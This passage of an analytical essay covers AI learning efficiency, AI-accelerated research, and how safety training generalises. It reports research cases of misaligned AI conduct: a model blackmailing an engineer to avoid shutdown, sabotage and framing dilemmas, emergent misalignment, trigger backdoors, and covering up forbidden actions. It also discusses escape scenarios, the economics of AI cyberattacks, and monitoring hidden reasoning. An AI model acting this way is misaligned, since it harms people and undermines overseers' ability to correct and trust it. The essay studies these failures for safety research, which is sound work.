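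Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public measure combines many test scores, so it shows that progress sped up but not why. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, but that doesn't show why progress sped up either.

Doubling the pace would mean that AI was helping researchers enormously. Suppose that growth in computing power normally provides between a third and a half of all progress, and that it continues at its old rate. Software must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour increases, then

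speed-up in software = √(increase in labour)

Cotra calculates that a two- to threefold software speed-up implies a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's tentative estimate to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses this for another estimate, that each researcher is more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions. In Cotra's model, exactly doubling labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only help with coding, so the two estimates are compatible. But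 the eightfold increase in code is, by itself, much weaker evidence for a doubling of progress than it might seem.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured the help more directly. People had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a big gain from replacing one model with another, but the task suited data-hungry AI because a program's speed is easy to measure.

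Models do much worse at research that requires judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues included such tasks in METR's latest tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are the sceptics' best recent evidence, and they are what one would expect if there is little data from which to learn research taste.

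Google DeepMind's experience seems to differ from Anthropic's. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. But on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI was helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

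The two statements needn't conflict. AI can help at many stages without shortening the whole process, if researchers still have to wait for experiments or decide what to try. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview. But the October finding deserves more weight, because the laboratory chief was explaining a run of successful launches rather than reporting a measurement. That finding and the redactions at Anthropic leave real doubt about how widespread the speed-up is.

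Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of progress would not prove that an explosion is coming. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling from extra labour would show that progress can speed up without more computing power, but the lack of computing power could still become a barrier later. Some of the recent progress may also have come from easy gains in reinforcement learning. Davidson adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and doubts that society could handle that pace.

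Human-like sample efficiency doesn't seem necessary for AI progress to start becoming too fast to manage. AI systems that learn slowly can write code, run experiments and find improvements that a computer can measure. It is uncertain whether they can take over the rest of the research. If they can't, the most plausible reason is their weak judgement.

### Dangers that do need fast learning

Learning quickly matters most clearly for a system that has to act for a long time in a setting nobody prepared it for. A model that escaped its developer's control and wanted to keep running would have to obtain money and computers, deal with suspicious people and recover from mistakes, all without a training run to fix its weaknesses. Notes would help it, as they helped the agents on the message board. But hundreds of those agents worked on the problem and still held on to a false belief about their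 surroundings for days. Over months, errors like that would probably expose the system or leave it without resources. Fast learning is less important if the system can do what it wants in the first few hours.

Opponents create a similar problem, because they change the situation on purpose. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, and that a model is not penalised for setting off an alert. In a real network, one failed attempt might lead the defenders to close the route the attacker was using and watch for the next attempt. Irregular's tests include recovering from failures midway through an attack, and GPT-6 Astra's average success rose to 59 per cent from Sol's 27. But those failures don't involve a defender who studies the attacker and responds. Bouchard made the same point about AlphaStar's chances in a long series of matches.

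An attacker can often avoid a long contest with defenders who adapt. If a break-in takes five hours and the defenders respond the next day, they are too late. Attackers can also move on to another target. AISI's quickest run cost $50. At that price per attempt, a model that succeeded against only one company in a hundred would cost $5,000 per success. Fast learning therefore matters most for attacks on a particular, well-defended target, and for conflicts that last long enough for both sides to change their methods. In those conflicts, the defenders may also have AI, and they know their own network better than the attacker does.

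The third case is jobs with little data. Forethought thinks AI could learn most occupations from recordings of many people at work, but some skills are specific to one role in one organisation. To learn those, AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, and a system that needed thousands of times as much experience as an apprentice could not get enough that way.

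These dangers may only be delayed. Forethought expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of an intelligence explosion, and describes several ways this could happen. Researchers might find better training methods or a new approach. Models might also learn more from data they generate themselves, or get much better at learning within a session, perhaps by storing internal "thoughts" instead of written notes. Byrnes fears that people will suddenly find a method for learning from less data, whereas Forethought expects AI to do much of the searching. Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

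If nobody finds a way for AI to learn faster, people will keep many of the jobs that AI depends on. Some of the technicians who maintain power stations and chip factories have skills that are mostly not written down. A system that can't learn those skills from a few months of working alongside a technician will still depend on the technician, however good it is at mathematics or hacking.

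## Whether safety training suffers from the same data hunger

Developers use much the same methods to teach a model good behaviour as to teach it skills. If skills work only on inputs similar to the training examples, good behaviour may too, and poor generalisation would then make a system more dangerous at a given level of ability. The learning-theory formula for how many examples a learner needs likewise guarantees a low error rate only on new examples from the same source as the training examples.

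In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". A developer can't safely let a powerful system try to go rogue for real and then correct it, so the training examples have to come from safe or simulated situations, and the good behaviour has to carry over to the dangerous ones.

Weak generalisation is dangerous when a system's abilities extend to more situations than its good behaviour does. If the two faded together, the system would be incompetent wherever it behaved badly, and would do little harm. Something like this dangerous case happened with Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025. The models could use software tools, but most of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without any. In one test, set in a fictional scenario, a model reading a company's emails learned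 that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair, and it sometimes blackmailed him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether other parts of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They now mostly blame the gap in safety training, which they think left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to have been tied to the character it was trained to play.

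### Good actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The most direct remedy was to fine-tune the model on responses that resisted the temptation in thousands of similar dilemmas written by Claude, but this helped surprisingly little.

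The researchers then changed how they produced the responses. They instructed the model to think carefully about ethics, honesty and established rules as it wrote, and removed these instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every example, but it was now more likely to explain why, and training on these examples worked much better.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
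|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples, which were the least like the test, showed Claude giving thoughtful advice to a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude had no tools and did not face such a choice itself. Three million tokens contain about as many words as a child in one of Frank's talkative homes hears in ten weeks.

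Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had also trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies of a test is therefore risky, because a model can pass the test while the problem remains.

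The researchers also tried to change what the model expected of AIs before fine-tuning, by training it on invented documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These figures cover only one of the three dilemmas, so they aren't comparable with the table. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

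*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first trained on documents describing different values. What a model learns from an example depends on its prior, as it did with the artificial languages that McCoy and Griffiths used.

So safety training doesn't always need a lot of data, but it seems to need the right data. Most of the difference came from one step in preparing the advice examples, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The model could evidently reason about ethics already, so the training may mostly have brought out that ability, much as training on a single mathematics problem brought out methods that a model already had. If so, teaching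 a value that people have rarely written about could take much more data.

Better methods haven't removed the problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but Lindsey's team has investigated failures of Claude that include attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

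Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more hopeful evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten failures already had public tests that the agents could use to check their fixes, and poor generalisation is most worrying for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

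### Bad behaviour that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could have broad, unintended effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

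*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind them. The variety of examples also mattered, since the effect was much weaker when Betley and colleagues used only 500 different examples and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

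Training on insecure code made behaviour worse by about 20 percentage points, and training on advice about dilemmas improved it by about as much. This is a loose comparison because the models and questions were different, but it shows that very little data can change a pretrained model's behaviour a lot.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less sweeping than it first appeared. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then gave them 822 prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged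 −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

This figure is probably somewhat flattering, because it comes from the layer of each network that gave the best result. A language model also rated the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones. Still, the pattern appeared in all twelve combinations and across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" and reports that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear.

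Format also had a big effect. When Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with good behaviour. When they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, the training carried over better to tests that involved tools, even though the model never needed the tools in training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more easily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor tends to misbehave as a tutor in other subjects too.

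Several researchers have attributed emergent misalignment to the model taking on an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this, because a model told to act evil does so however far a prompt is from the training data. They also looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to misalignment. When they identified this direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model behaved worse. This is good evidence against a single mechanism that every kind of bad data triggers. It doesn't rule out personas altogether, since training could make a persona more likely to appear in some contexts than in others.

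Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. That would help explain why harm seems to spread so easily, because careless training only has to damage the good behaviour that the developer had to build. But erosion alone can't fully explain the results, or the educational examples should have done similar damage.

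Part of the contrast between good and bad behaviour also comes from the standards people apply. Researchers say misalignment has spread broadly if a model gives terrible answers to a fifth of unrelated questions, but they say safety training has generalised poorly if it prevents a fifth of the failures in new situations. Good and bad behaviour could therefore spread equally well and still be described in opposite ways.

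These experiments don't support the idea that a model always needs a huge amount of data to change its behaviour. But developers can't yet reliably predict what a model will learn from a small amount. The best predictors so far, such as distance in the network's activations, came from experiments in which researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

### Systems that keep learning after release

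A model that kept learning after release would make this problem harder because, as Patel warns, tests done before release would soon be out of date. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and each one's copy learns separately. Checking that a copy's failure rate is below one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 tests, so checking every copy every day would take about 30 million tests a day. If the provider instead combined what the copies learned into one shared update, it could test that update once before sending it out.

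Not every change would make a model less safe. The improvement that Kutasov and colleagues achieved lasted through further training, and the model's behaviour kept improving. But that training was also meant to make the model harmless. A company's own work might, like Betley's insecure code, contain bad examples that nobody intended as lessons in behaviour.

Providers could aim their tests at the prompts closest to what a copy had just learned. This is a conjecture based on the results of Li, Dai and colleagues, and even in their experiments distance explained only about half of the variation. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would have missed the problem.

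Another option is to monitor the model while it works. So far this has mostly meant reading its outputs and written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's activations directly.

Fast learning could also make a system easier to correct. A person who has given a customer bad advice may need to be corrected only once, and a model that learned as efficiently might need only a few corrections. The easy fixes that Chen and colleagues found give this idea some support, but it is still conjecture for a system that learns quickly on the job. The same ability would let a dishonest user teach the system bad habits with a few examples.

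Adding more corrections also has limits, however quickly a system learns. Suppose a developer catches a model lying and trains it on honest answers to the same questions. Those examples fit the rule "never lie", but they fit "never lie when someone is likely to find out" equally well, because the developer corrected only the lies it had caught. More examples of the same kind would also fit both rules. A faster learner would settle on one of them sooner, but which one would depend on its prior.

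This may be why explaining the reasons helped so much in Kutasov's experiments. An explanation of why lying is wrong fits the first rule much better than the second. A developer could also train on a wider range of decisions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including decisions about whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the chance arose, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

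A model may also learn the reasons without fully adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, Kutasov's models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.
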